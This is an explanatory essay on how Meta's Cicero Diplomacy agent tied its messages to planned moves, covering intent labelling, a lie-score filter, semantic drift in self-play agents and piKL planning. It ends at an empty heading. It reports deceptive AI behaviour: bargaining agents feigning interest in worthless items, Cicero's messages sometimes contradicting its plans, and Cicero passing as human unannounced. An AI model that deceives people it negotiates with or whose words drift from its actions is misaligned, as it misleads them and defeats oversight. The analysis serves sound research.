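# Cicero's intents: how Meta's Diplomacy agent tied its messages to its plans, and how readable that made it

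## Diplomacy, Cicero and why agents' language becomes unreadable

Cicero is a computer program that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with the other players in ordinary English. Meta announced it in November 2022, and Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how it works in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Before Cicero writes to another player, one part of the program works out a set of moves, which Meta called the message's intent. A language model then writes the message to fit those moves. Both the intent and the message are readable, so a person with the logs of a game can check whether they agree, which nobody can do with a human negotiator.

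### The game

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling one European power on the eve of the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. A player with more supply centers can keep more armies and fleets, and a player who gets 18, a majority, wins outright. Most games end instead by agreement or at a date fixed in advance, and a scoring rule then divides the points according to the supply centers each player holds.

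Each turn starts with players writing to one another privately, in pairs. They can discuss anything, and their promises aren't binding. Then all seven players submit their orders simultaneously. An order is an instruction to one unit for one turn, and a player's action is the full set of orders they submit that turn.

Players write orders in a shorthand. "A MUN - BUR" orders the army (A) in Munich to move to Burgundy. All units are equally strong, so if a French army is in Burgundy and stays there, the army from Munich can't move in. A nearby unit can help by giving up its own move to add its strength to another unit's, which is called support. "NTH S BEL - HOL", an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, means that the unit in the North Sea supports the unit in Belgium in its move to Holland (this version of the shorthand leaves out the letters for army and fleet). If a single unit is defending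 Holland, it faces two, and the attack succeeds.

The supporting and moving units may belong to different players, which is why Diplomacy involves so much talk. Suppose England has the fleet in the North Sea and France has the army in Belgium. England's support is wasted unless France orders the army to Holland that turn. If England promises support and then sends the fleet somewhere else, France's attack may well fail. Players therefore name specific units and places in many of their messages, and anyone can check those messages against the orders once the turn is over.

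### Programs with a fixed vocabulary

Programmers have been building Diplomacy players for decades, and the early ones that negotiated did so in code. In 2002 a group of them released a shared protocol, the Diplomacy Artificial Intelligence Development Environment (DAIDE), and bots called Albert, SillyNegoBot and DipBlue followed, as *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) recounts. A DAIDE message consists of three-letter tokens and brackets. *Coding Press*, a set of notes by Albert's author on how the bot negotiates, gives the example PRP(PCE(ENG FRA)), which proposes (PRP) peace (PCE) between England and France. The specification, DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax*, also fixes the possible answers. A bot can accept (YES), reject (REJ), refuse to discuss the matter (BWX), or signal that the message was too complicated for it (HUH).

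The full vocabulary is larger, with levels running from 0, which allows no negotiation, to 130. From level 20 a bot can propose a particular order. For example, PRP (XDO ((ENG FLT EDI) SUP (ENG FLT LON) MTO NTH)) proposes that the English fleet in Edinburgh support the English fleet in London in moving to the North Sea. At level 80 a bot can demand an explanation for moves that went against an earlier message, and there is also a token for "I'm sorry".

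Anyone with the specification can read these messages, and two readers will mostly interpret them the same way, although DAIDE leaves a few terms, including "peace", loosely defined. The fixed vocabulary doesn't ensure that messages are true, so a bot can propose peace and attack anyway.

The bigger problem was that ordinary players don't write in DAIDE's language. They ask "Did Turkey talk to you?" or complain about last turn's attack on Sevastopol, two examples from *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later study of Cicero's play. Enthusiasts once played a humans-only game in DAIDE, but a bot that knew only DAIDE had nobody to negotiate with in a normal online league. In 2019, researchers brought neural networks to Diplomacy with DipNet, an agent that learned by imitating the moves of about 150,000 games. They left out negotiation messages altogether.

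### What happens when agents learn language by playing

One way to build a program that negotiates in English is to train it on human conversations and then improve it through self-play, where it plays copies of itself and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. Self-play has a strong record, and in finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee does not extend to games where players gain by cooperating, and it gives no reason to expect that words will keep their meanings.

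Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, ran into this with a much simpler negotiation. Two agents see the same handful of books, hats and balls. Each has private values for them, adding up to 10 points, and the two must agree in English on who gets what. If they don't agree, both score zero. An agent trained only to imitate 5,808 human dialogues wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so the researchers had agents bargain with each other and used the points they won as the training reward. When both agents learned at once, their language stopped being English. Lewis's slides for a talk on this work, *Deal of No Deal?*, include samples such as "balls have zero to me to me to me to me". Facebook's post about the research, *Deal or no deal*, described the agents as having "developed their own language for negotiating". That may be an overstatement, because the repeated words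 could have stood for quantities or could have been junk that didn't lower the agents' scores.

To keep the agents' language readable, Lewis and colleagues kept using the human data. They froze one of the two agents, so that the learner always faced a partner trained on human English, and after every four rounds of learning from points they added one round of imitating the human data. The learner then beat the imitation agent by 7.1 points to 4.2, but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. Its predictions of human text also became slightly less accurate, though the researchers point out that this might reflect different choices about what to ask for rather than worse English. Their strongest agents also learned to use readable English to feign interest in an item worth nothing to them so that they could "concede" it later.

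Why would words drift at all? Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, answer with a toy game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. The pair gets a reward of 1 if the button is right for the shape (red for the triangle, say), and the reward takes no account of which message passed between them. Let s be the probability that the instructor sends the message that fits the shape, and e the probability that the executor does what the message means in English. The pair succeeds if both of them follow English or if both of them reverse it, so the expected reward is

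se + (1 − s)(1 − e).

This has its maximum of 1 at two points. At s = e = 1, the words have their English meanings. At s = e = 0, "push red" reliably means blue, and the pair does just as well. Training changes s in proportion to e − ½ and e in proportion to s − ½, and Jacob and colleagues prove that if s + e starts below 1, the pair ends up with the reversed code. For example, if the executor starts with decent English, e = 0.7, and the instructor starts with poor English, s = 0.2, training initially raises s at a rate of 0.2 and lowers e at a rate of 0.3, so the executor unlearns English before the instructor learns it.

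Their remedy is to have two instructors share one executor, in games that pair the shapes and buttons in opposite ways. If the instructors start out alike, their effects on the executor cancel at first. Each instructor then has to adapt to the executor, and once they begin to, both push it further toward English. In this game, with an executor that starts above ½, the drift disappears.

This drift also occurs in a richer setting. Jacob and colleagues trained an instructor and an executor together on MiniRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which players build armies of units such as spearmen, archers and dragons. The instructor could only pick from the 500 most common instructions that people had written for the game. Joint training on wins and losses raised the pair's win rate against scripted opponents from 30.3% to 65.7%, but it also changed how the executor interpreted the instructions.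 The instructor might send "create spearman" and the executor would build a swordman. Training rewarded some of these changes. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordmen overall, so an executor that misreads "swordman" as "spearman" wins more often. To measure the drift, the researchers took the probability, for each kind of unit, that the executor built something other than the unit named, and added these up. The total was 2.98 after ordinary joint training. It was a third lower, at 1.98, when the executor had worked with several instructors in different versions of the game, though that still left considerable drift.

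The MiniRTS case is more worrying for anyone who hopes to understand an agent by reading its messages. Readers could see at a glance that something had gone wrong with the bargaining agents' text, but the MiniRTS messages read normally because people had written every sentence. Only a comparison with the units that got built could reveal that the sentences no longer meant what they seemed to mean.

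### How Cicero fits together

Mike Lewis and Athul Paul Jacob went on to work on Cicero, and Bakhtin and colleagues cite the two results as evidence that self-play can produce uninterpretable language while the agents do well at their task. The Cicero team had seen a version of the same problem in agents' moves. One of their self-play programs was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy without messages, but it played poorly in games with several humans because its moves went against the norms and expectations of the people it needed as allies.

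Cicero has three parts. A planner predicts what the other players will do and chooses Cicero's action. A dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, writes the messages. A set of filters then removes bad ones. The intent links the planner to the dialogue model. It is, roughly, the planned or proposed actions of Cicero and of the player it is writing to, for this turn and up to the next movement turn.

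Meta's announcement of the agent, *CICERO* (2022), describes how Cicero chooses its messages and moves. The agent first predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversations so far. It then refines the prediction by planning, which produces an intent for itself and its partner. The dialogue model writes several candidate messages from that intent, and filters remove any that are nonsense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position. For instance, if Cicero is playing Italy and the intent is for Italy to move into Bulgaria with Austria's support, the message to Austria might be "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Cicero recomputes its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and when the turn ends it submits its own part of the latest intent as its orders.

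The design also keeps self-play from changing the language. The dialogue model trained first on internet text, then learned to imitate human players from nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net. Self-play trained only the models behind the planner, without messages and with a penalty for straying too far from human play. So, unlike the executor in MiniRTS, the dialogue model was never rewarded for changing the meaning of a word to help it win. This removes one cause of drift, but it does not guarantee that a message matches the plan behind it. Meta acknowledged from the start that Cicero sometimes contradicted itself and that the filters missed some of these cases.

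### The league result

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league on webDiplomacy.net, sending 5,277 messages. The games were "blitz" Diplomacy, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and lasted under two hours. Play stopped at the end of game year 1908, and each player's score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centers they held. For example, a player with 10 centers against opponents with 8, 7, 5, 4, 0 and 0 would get 39% of the points.

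Cicero's mean score was 25.8% and its opponents' was 12.4%. The two figures are not independent, since the six opponents in each game share the rest of the score. An even split among seven players would give each 14.3%, so Cicero scored about 1.8 times the average. Bakhtin and colleagues also report that it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played five or more.

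Cicero's opponents did not know they were facing an AI. The website tells its users in general terms that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told the players about these games until the research was over. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected that players who knew would try to identify it and treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without dialogue, some players had said they tried to find the bot in order to attack it. No message sent during the 40 games suggests that any player recognized Cicero as an AI, although one voiced a suspicion in a chat afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped Cicero pass, because people in a hurry make odd mistakes too. A slower league, with longer and more detailed negotiations, would have been a harder test of its language.

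A high score is also weak evidence about the intents, because a strong planner might have done well even with a mediocre message writer. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* points out that the original results leave it unclear whether Cicero won through its use of English or through its strategy. Separate evidence is therefore needed on whether Cicero's messages tracked its plans closely enough for a reader to learn a message's purpose from the intent, and on whether the method would work in settings without a compact notation for plans and millions of human messages about them. Most later agents have taken a different approach. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) lets any language model play the full game and instructs it to write down its own intents for the turn, including which agreed moves it means to carry out. The same model therefore writes both the intents and the messages, whereas Cicero's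 intents came from a separate planner.

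## What an intent is and how training messages were labelled

Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the set of actions its sender and recipient will most probably carry out, on the current turn and several later ones, "if no further dialogue occurs after the message is received". This differs from the ordinary sense of an intent as something a speaker has in mind. In practice the later turns run up to the next movement turn. For a message sent in fall 1902, the intent covers the fall orders, any retreats, the new units each player builds in winter, and the orders for spring 1903. It includes all of the two players' units and no one else's.

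*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example. Turkey writes to Austria, "i want you to support me into the ION" (the Ionian Sea), and adds that it can't allow Italy in the Aegean. The intent for this message has 20 orders, 12 for Austria and 8 for Turkey. In two of the fall orders, Turkey's fleet in the Aegean moves to the Ionian Sea and Austria's fleet in Greece supports it, as Turkey requested. Most of the others, such as an Austrian army's move from Vienna to Galicia, are unrelated to the message.

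The intent doesn't include Turkey's reason (the worry about Italy) or any private motive. If Turkey secretly wanted the Ionian Sea as a base for attacking Austria a year later, the 20 orders could be the same.

An intent contains only orders, so it also leaves out the speech act, which is what a speaker does by saying something, such as asking, promising or threatening. Turkey could ask for the support, thank Austria for offering it, or threaten to attack Austria unless it came, all with the same intent. DAIDE's code for the older bots did record the speech act, with tokens such as PRP for a proposal.

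An intent is also different from the orders that the players finally submit. Austria might refuse, or Turkey might drop the idea after hearing something from Russia. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* uses separate terms for the orders a player plans before any talk ("initial intents"), the moves a message conveys ("communicative intent") and the final orders. Meta used "intent" to mean what a message conveyed when the team labelled human messages, and the planner's current plan during Cicero's games.

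By Meta's definition, every message has an intent, even "How are you today?", because the two players will submit some orders whatever they talk about. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports hand annotations of 8,878 utterances from human games. About half of them (4,412) had no move content, such as "Lemme think about your idea", and only 598, or 7%, gave complete information about a move. Most of the rest left out something like the type, location or nationality of a unit, which the other player could work out from the board. An intent, as a full set of orders for two players, therefore nearly always contains more than the message does.

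### Training on messages and intents together

Meta trained the dialogue model to predict human messages. Without intents, it would have learned p(y | x), the probability of a message y given its context x. The context included the sender's conversations with all six other players, the board, recent orders, the time since the last message and the sender's rating on a scale from 1 to 5. (In play, Meta set the rating to 5 so that the model would imitate better players.) A model trained this way would write what a good human player might write in the situation, but a planner could not control which moves it discussed.

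Bakhtin and colleagues trained it to learn p(y | x, z) instead, where z is the intent. For each human message, training reduced the quantity

−Σₖ log p_θ(yₖ | x, y₍<ₖ₎, z).

Here yₖ is the kth token of the message (a word or piece of a word), y₍<ₖ₎ stands for the tokens before it, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The sum is large when the model gives low probability to the words the person actually wrote. (At one point the appendix prints the expression as p(x | y, z), which has the message and the context the wrong way round.)

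Suppose a player wrote that they would move to the North Sea. From the context alone, the model might give the word "North" a probability of 0.3, for a loss of −log 0.3, or about 1.2. If z includes the order LON - NTH (London to the North Sea), a model that uses z might give the word a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Training therefore rewards the model for using z whenever z helps to predict the words. But if the intents labelled in the training data often disagree with the messages, the model learns to ignore z, and then z is useless for controlling what the model writes.

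The model did make some use of the intents. When the researchers added them, its perplexity on human messages it hadn't trained on fell from 7.94 to 7.70. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. The drop is modest, as one would expect given how many messages don't mention a move, but it is three times the 0.08 drop from adding the board and the other information about the game.

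Earlier work had already separated the planning of a dialogue from its wording, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. The work they consider closest to theirs involved agents that negotiated trades in the board game Settlers of Catan using a small, fixed set of signals. Cicero's model, by contrast, had to learn from unrestricted English, and webDiplomacy's records contain messages and orders but no intents. There were almost 13 million messages, too many to label by hand, so Meta trained another language model, which it called the intent model, to label them.

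### Why not use the orders people played?

The orders that a message's sender and recipient entered at the end of the turn, which the website recorded, are an unreliable label for the message because they often don't match it. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate their method with a conversation in which England asks France, "Do you want NTH to support BEL?", offering to have the fleet in the North Sea support the army in Belgium where it stands. France replies that the army is moving to Holland. England agrees to support that move, and both players enter the orders. Both are honest, but the plan changed after England's question, so labelling the question with the final orders would pair an offer to support an army staying put with orders for that army to move.

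Lies cause a worse problem. Suppose England promises to support the move to Holland and then sends its fleet against Belgium. The promise would be labelled with the attack. If this happened in 15 human games, and in 5 others England openly announced the attack on Belgium before making it (these numbers are invented), a model trained on the 20 messages would learn that a player planning to attack Belgium usually promises support. When the planner gave it a plan to attack Belgium, it would write a false promise about 75% of the time.

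### The labelling procedure

To fix this, Meta labelled each message with the orders that an honest sender and a willing recipient would enter based on it. The intent model had to predict those orders, but its training examples also paired conversations with the orders people actually played, even when they had lied. So the team first removed the turns in which someone had probably lied.

Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so the researchers looked for signs of them in what players would say afterwards. They wrote a set M of messages such as "you lied to me last turn", and used a dialogue model trained without intents to estimate how likely a player would be to open the next turn with one of them. The lie score of a turn is

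L(sₜ, Dₜ) = max_{i,j} Σ_{m∈M} P_{i→j}(m | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the game on turn t, Dₜ is that turn's dialogue, sₜ₊₁ is the state after everyone has moved, and P_{i→j}(m | ...) is the probability that player i sends message m to player j. The sum adds up the probabilities of the different accusations. Because the formula takes the maximum over all pairs of players, one apparent betrayal is enough to give the whole turn a high score. Meta dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

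This is clever because the model's knowledge of when people complain substitutes for labelled examples of lying. But the score measures grounds for complaint, so an honest player who mistypes an order may get the same accusation as a liar, and a lie that no one notices may produce no accusation at all. The team also chose the 5% cutoff, so it isn't an estimate of how often people lie. Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, the team wrote only that many players lie and that the best ones do so very infrequently. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how many of the lies in the data the score caught.

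The team then trained the intent model on the remaining 95% of turns. It started from BART-large, an existing language model that the team had already trained to predict Diplomacy messages. The intent model took much the same input as the dialogue model and produced a list of orders as text.

To label a message from player A to player B, the researchers cut off the conversation immediately after that message, so that nothing either player said later could affect the prediction. When the intent model predicted A's orders, it had all of A's conversations up to that point. Those with other players matter because the label has to cover all of A's units, including those A has promised to use elsewhere. When the model predicted B's orders, it had only the messages between A and B, which signalled that B was coordinating with A alone.

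Finally, they inserted two made-up messages, in which A and B each tell the other, "I've entered those orders." When A has made a request like "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", these messages make the intent model most likely to predict that B agrees. Otherwise it might predict that B refuses, and the label would then leave out the move A was asking about.

In the conversation between England and France, the procedure labels messages differently. The researchers cut the dialogue after England's opening question and insert the confirmations, and the intent model then predicts that the English fleet will support Belgium (NTH S BEL) and that the French army will hold (BEL H). England's later message, "Alright i'll support you in", comes after France has explained the move to Holland, so its label is NTH S BEL - HOL for England and BEL - HOL for France. The researchers train the dialogue model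 on both messages, each with its own label, although the players submitted only one set of orders.

The labels don't quite fit Meta's definition of an intent. Meta defines an intent on the assumption that nobody writes anything further, but the labelling procedure adds two more messages. If France makes a silly request that Germany would certainly refuse, the intent as defined should include Germany's refusal, or at least whatever Germany does after refusing, but the label shows Germany doing what France asked. I think the label is the better choice here, since a model can only learn to phrase a request if the label contains the thing requested. But this means the label describes what the message proposes rather than forecasting what the players will do, as the definition seems to require.

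The protection against lies is also incomplete. Suppose England tells Germany that it will attack Belgium, then tells France that it will support Belgium. The intent model has both conversations when it predicts England's orders. The inserted confirmation to France should make it more likely to predict support, but Bakhtin and colleagues don't say how often this works when a player tells two others different things. Whenever it fails, the dialogue model gets a promise of support labelled with an attack, which is the kind of example the team was trying to avoid.

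### Testing the labels

To test the intent model, members of the team labelled 194 messages by hand with the orders each one reflected. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" was labelled A MUN - BUR. They then counted how often the model's predicted orders included the hand-labelled ones. For the basic model, this happened in 77% of messages. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised the figure to 87%, inserting the confirmations raised it to 93%, and removing the turns with high lie scores raised it to 97%.

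The lie filter made the smallest difference, about eight messages out of 194. The model had reached 93% without it, which suggests that human orders usually match the conversation closely enough for a predictor to learn the connection. But the researchers added the improvements one after another, so the gains might have been different in another order. They don't report a separate figure for cutting off the conversation.

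The test checks only whether the orders a message mentions appear in the label. The intent model couldn't do well by listing every possible move, because a unit can have only one order per turn, but the other orders in the label could still be wrong. In the Turkish example, a label with the right orders for the two fleets would pass even if its orders for the armies were wrong. Such errors probably do little harm in training, because the words of the message don't depend on those armies. They would matter more to anyone using the labels as a record of what the human players were planning. The test also can't show much about the many messages that mention no moves, because they give an annotator nothing to write down.

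### Learning from liars without learning to lie

Meta trained the dialogue model on all the messages, including deceptive ones, apart from 20,563 that the team set aside for validation. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) wrongly write in *AI Deception* that Meta trained Cicero on the "truthful" subset of the data. Meta used that subset for the intent model, which produced the labels.

A lie can be good training material if its label matches its wording. If the procedure works, England's promises in the 15 games where it promised support and then attacked have support as their label, because an honest player would have ordered support after writing them. The model learns from them how people phrase a promise of support, even though these players were lying. Only the 5 open announcements still have an attack as their label, so a model given a plan to attack should announce the attack if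 it mentions it at all.

During a game, the planner's actual plan replaces the label. In another of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, England suggests a "bounce" in the English Channel, in which both players order a unit there so that neither gets in. France declines because it has to move to the Mid-Atlantic Ocean to guard against Italy. The planner then supplies the moves London to the North Sea for England and Brest to the Mid-Atlantic for France, and the dialogue model writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then." A model that followed its intents perfectly would make a false promise only if it were given a false intent. Cicero's planner supplied the move it currently planned to play, though the dialogue model did not always follow that intent.

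On Reddit, ClayStep credited the language model with good moves that Cicero had suggested to a human player, and Meta's team replied that the planner had found them. Brown and colleagues say they used orders as intents partly so that the dialogue model wouldn't have to learn which moves were legal or wise. It therefore made fewer mistakes about them.

The method can work less well when the plan is hostile. Players rarely warn their victims before attacking, so the training data contains few honest announcements of attacks. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a hostile plan sometimes gave the dialogue model an intent unlike those it had trained on, and language models are less reliable with unfamiliar input.

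### Richer intents that Meta rejected

The team considered having the intent also specify which of the planned orders a message should focus on, what other players were going to do, or what tone to take. If the intent had specified the focus, the planner could have made the dialogue model discuss the fleet in Greece and not mention the army in Vienna.

Bakhtin and colleagues give three reasons for not using richer intents, such as ones that specify tone. First, richer intents are harder to label on human messages. The website's records provided millions of examples of the orders players gave after a conversation, but nothing comparable exists for tone. Second, they are harder for the planner to choose. A planner can estimate how many supply centers a move is likely to win, but it would need a different kind of model to work out whether to sound friendly or stern. Third, the more details an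 intent specifies, the more likely it is that the combination never came up in training.

These are good practical reasons, but the choice left much of each message outside the planner's control. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their intents couldn't direct Cicero to reveal information strategically, ask questions or explain its actions. If Cicero had sent the Turkish message, the planner would have supplied the orders for the two fleets, and the dialogue model would have had to generate the reason about Italy itself. One of the model's common weaknesses, according to Brown and colleagues, was explaining the reasoning behind a complex set of actions.

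## How Cicero chose its intents during a game

To label human messages for training, Meta used the intent model to infer which orders fitted each message. During a game, Cicero had to choose the orders before writing a message. Its planner first chose Cicero's own orders for the current turn by predicting what the other six players would do and finding a good response. It then added an action for the player Cicero was writing to and a guess at the next few turns. These parts of the intent were calculated differently, and only Cicero's own orders for the current turn were a plan in the ordinary sense.

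### Cutting millions of actions to 35

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022), which studies the version of the game without messages, puts the average number of legal orders for a unit at 26. A player with five units therefore has about 26⁵, or 12 million, possible actions. The planner can't evaluate them all, so it starts by cutting each player's options to 35.

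Cicero uses an anchor policy to estimate how likely a human player would be to take each possible action. The estimates come from a language model that Meta trained on webDiplomacy games to predict all seven players' orders from the board, the recent orders and one player's conversations. The model had no access to conversations between two other players, because Cicero can't read those during a game.

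The planner draws 30 actions for each player from the anchor policy. Sampling from this policy is slow and can miss strong moves that people rarely play. The planner therefore also draws up to 1,024 actions from a faster model, which Meta trained through self-play without dialogue, and keeps the 30 most likely under that model. From the combined 60, it selects the 35 with the highest anchor probabilities. If the two lists don't overlap, at least five of the 35 must come from the self-play model, but the planner can still discard an excellent move that almost no human would play.

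### Predicting the other players with piKL

The simplest prediction would be that everyone follows the anchor policy, but Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of a false message distorting that prediction. With Cicero playing England, the imitation model gave a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army by sea to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave 85% to a convoy to Belgium, as Russia wanted. In human games, people mostly write such messages after a real agreement, so the model had learned to predict the move whenever a message like this appeared. Anyone who noticed this could have manipulated an agent that simply imitated people.

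Cicero's planner therefore also considers what each action is worth to the player taking it. It uses piKL, an algorithm that Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. piKL treats each turn as a small game in which player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, and uᵢ is player i's expected share of the final score when everyone follows these policies. The estimate of uᵢ comes from a value network, a neural network trained through self-play that takes in a board and outputs a predicted final score for each player, with no reasons attached. τᵢ is player i's anchor policy. The last term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

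D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) = Σₐ πᵢ(a) log(πᵢ(a) / τᵢ(a)),

where the sum runs over player i's possible actions a. It is zero if πᵢ and τᵢ are identical, and grows as πᵢ puts more probability on actions that τᵢ makes rare. The number λ, which can't be negative, sets the price of departing from human habits.

Each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, so piKL approaches the answer by repetition. On iteration t, it computes

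πᵢ^Δt(aᵢ) ∝ τᵢ(aᵢ) exp(Qᵢ^(t−1)(aᵢ) / λ),

πᵗ = ((t − 1)/t) πᵗ⁻¹ + (1/t) π^Δt.

Qᵢ^(t−1)(aᵢ) is player i's expected score from action aᵢ if the others follow their average policies up to iteration t − 1. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so piKL scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy πᵢ^Δt shifts the human probabilities toward actions with higher scores. The second line mixes the new policies into the running average πᵗ, so the hundredth iteration can change the average by at most 1%. Jacob and colleagues prove that the process converges to an equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the best available given the others' policies and the penalty for departing from the anchor.

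Suppose England has promised to support France, and the anchor policy gives a 90% chance to the support and 10% to an attack on France. Suppose also that the attack would add 0.03 to England's expected score, where an outright win scores 1. (These numbers are invented.) The update multiplies the odds of an attack by exp(0.03/λ). With λ = 0.3, this factor is only 1.1, and the predicted chance of an attack is 11%. With λ = 0.03, the factor is 2.7 and the chance is 23%. With λ = 0.01, the factor is 20 and the chance is 69%. In general, a gain in expected score equal to λ multiplies the odds of the better action by e, or about 2.7.

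Some players keep their agreements and others break them when they can gain by it, so no single λ describes all players. Cicero uses a variant called DiL-piKL, which samples a λ for each player on every iteration. Bakhtin and colleagues chose six equally likely values between 0.001 and 0.3, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The chance of England's attack, averaged over these six values, is about 53%. England's promise makes the support more likely through the anchor policy, and the profit from breaking it makes the attack more likely through the expected score, so the planner accounts for a possible lie without a separate lie detector.

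The planner raises λ in positions where the eventual score is very uncertain, because Meta's team had the informal impression that people respond less to small differences in value in such positions. On the first turn, it multiplies every λ by 10 to reproduce the variety of openings that people play.

The evidence that piKL predicts people well comes mostly from games without messages. Jacob and colleagues tested its predictions on 226 human games, and played 700 games for each version against six copies of an agent that only imitated people. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than planning with no penalty, and its predictions were about 6% more accurate. Staying close to human habits therefore improved the agent's own results, at least when the penalty was mild. These experiments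 can't show how well the method judges promises, because the players had no way to make them.

### One opponent at a time

The planner runs piKL separately with each of the six opponents, using only Cicero's conversation with that player. Running it for all seven players together would give them information they don't have. For example, if Cicero is Italy and has discussed a move to Venice with Austria, France's predicted policy would adjust to that move, although France never heard about it. In each of a run's 256 iterations, the planner samples an action for Cicero and one for the opponent, fills in the other five players' actions with the self-play model, and scores the resulting board with the value network.

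This produces six separate predictions, which leave out any deals among the other players. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Germany has privately agreed to support a French attack on either the Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero has no information about which. Cicero might then predict a 50% chance that France attacks each region and a 50% chance that Germany supports an attack on each. If the planner treated the two predictions as independent, Germany would support the wrong attack half the time in its calculations.

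To restore the connection, the planner samples 1,000 joint actions, each containing one action for every opponent, and gives each joint action a the weight

w(a) = π_RL(a) / Πⱼ π_RL(aⱼ).

π_RL is the self-play model's probability, and aⱼ is the action of player j. The top of the fraction is the probability of the whole combination, and the bottom is what that probability would be if the players acted independently. Say the model gives 45% to each of the two matching combinations and 5% to each of the two mismatched ones. The weights are then 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, and the matching combinations end up with 90% of the total. The self-play model has no access to the German–French conversation. But Meta trained it to stay close to human play, so it reproduces the way human allies' moves tend to go together.

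### Choosing Cicero's own action

With this joint prediction π₋ᵢ in hand, Cicero chooses the action aᵢ that maximises

uᵢ(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ log τᵢ(aᵢ), with λ = 0.003.

The first term is the action's expected score against the other players' predicted moves. In the second, τᵢ(aᵢ) is the anchor policy's probability that a human in Cicero's position would play this action after these conversations. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so the second term is a penalty that grows as the action gets less likely.

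Suppose action A fits the dialogue ten times better than action B, with τ = 0.5 for A and 0.05 for B. B's penalty is larger by 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007, so Cicero chooses B only if B's expected score is higher than A's by more than that. The calculation below gives A an expected score of 0.200, and B first 0.205 and then 0.210.

| | Expected score u | Probability τ | 0.003 × ln τ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
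| Action A | 0.200 | 0.5 | −0.0021 | 0.1979 |
| Action B, smaller gain | 0.205 | 0.05 | −0.0090 | 0.1960 |
| Action B, larger gain | 0.210 | 0.05 | −0.0090 | 0.2010 |

Cicero plays A when B's gain is the smaller one and B when it is the larger one. The threshold of 0.007 is about a twentieth of an average player's share of the score, so the dialogue determines the choice only when the actions are close in value. The penalty still had more weight than in Diplodocus, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues had built for games without messages. Diplodocus used λ = 0.0001 for its own play after the first turn, so a gain of 0.0002 would outweigh the same tenfold difference. Meta doesn't report how often the penalty changed Cicero's choice.

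The term λ log τ penalizes actions that people would be unlikely to take after a similar dialogue, so it penalizes broken promises only indirectly. Once Cicero has written that it will support France, the support usually becomes more likely under τ, and the penalty for dropping it grows. But in a position where people often promise peace and then attack, an attack can have a high τ despite the promise, and the penalty is then small. The penalty also applies to the action as a whole. If Cicero keeps its promise to support France but gives an odd order to a fleet on the other side of the map, τ may be low because of the fleet.

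### How a reply changes the plan

Bakhtin and colleagues show how the planner responds to three different replies in the same position. Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England, and both would do better to end it. Cicero has just proposed a truce so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy.

In one version, England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. The planner predicts with 85% probability that England will retreat to the North Sea. Cicero withdraws its fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England instead says it can't trust Cicero after fighting it all game, the planner predicts an attack with about 90% probability. Cicero then attacks Edinburgh with its fleet and keeps its armies on the coast.

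In the remaining reply, England makes a friendly offer to leave the Channel if Cicero moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. The planner rejects this because emptying those regions would leave Cicero too exposed. Cicero still withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place to defend the coast. An agent that followed the anchor policy alone might have accepted the whole offer, much as the imitation model was misled by Russia's false thanks.

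Meta picked this position to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often replies mattered. The league games offer a broader check. For each turn, the researchers compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given before any messages. They counted how often Cicero supported another player's move, or another player supported Cicero's, and the supported move took place. This happened 2.1 times per game with the earlier orders and 2.6 times with the final ones. Talking therefore improved Cicero's coordination, but the human players in the same games still did much better, at 3.5.

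### Three parts, three origins

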